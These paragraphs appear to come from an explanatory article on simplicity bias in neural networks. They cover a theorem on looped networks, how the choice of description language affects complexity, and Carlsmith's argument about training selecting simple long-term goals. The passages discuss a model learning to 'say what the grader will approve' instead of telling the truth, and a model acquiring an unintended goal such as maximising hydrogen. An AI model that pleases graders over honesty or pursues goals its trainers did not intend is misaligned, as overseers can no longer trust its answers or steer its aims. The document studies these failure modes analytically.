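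The theorem covers networks that apply the same layers in a loop, with unlimited memory and weights of fixed precision. It concerns the network with the smallest norm, and Musat notes that it leaves out the dynamics of training. The theorem also doesn't imply that random weights favour short programs. When Musat let the size of a looped network go to infinity and drew its weights independently, either almost no networks had a small norm or almost none ever produced any output.

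Even if the bias were perfectly linked to program length, we would still have to choose a programming language. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant, but that constant can be larger than the difference in K between two goals. The pleasing rule would be very short in a language with a built-in command for "what the grader will approve". For this reason, *Solomonoff induction* (2026) treats finding a particular simplicity bias as only a starting point for explaining generalisation.

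The norm also depends on what the network has already learned. In the earlier example, a score of 1 requires a weight of 1 on honesty but only 0.5 on approval, although "tell the truth" is at least as short in English as "say what the grader will approve". If pretraining had made the honesty feature four times as strong, the honest rule would need a weight of only 0.25, with no change to either English description.

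Carlsmith points out that if training strongly favoured the simplest long-term goal, whatever path it took, and that goal happened to be maximising hydrogen, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with that goal instead. Carlsmith doubts this prediction, and notes that hydrogen is probably not a simple concept for people, whereas a threat is, because threats mattered much more in human evolution.
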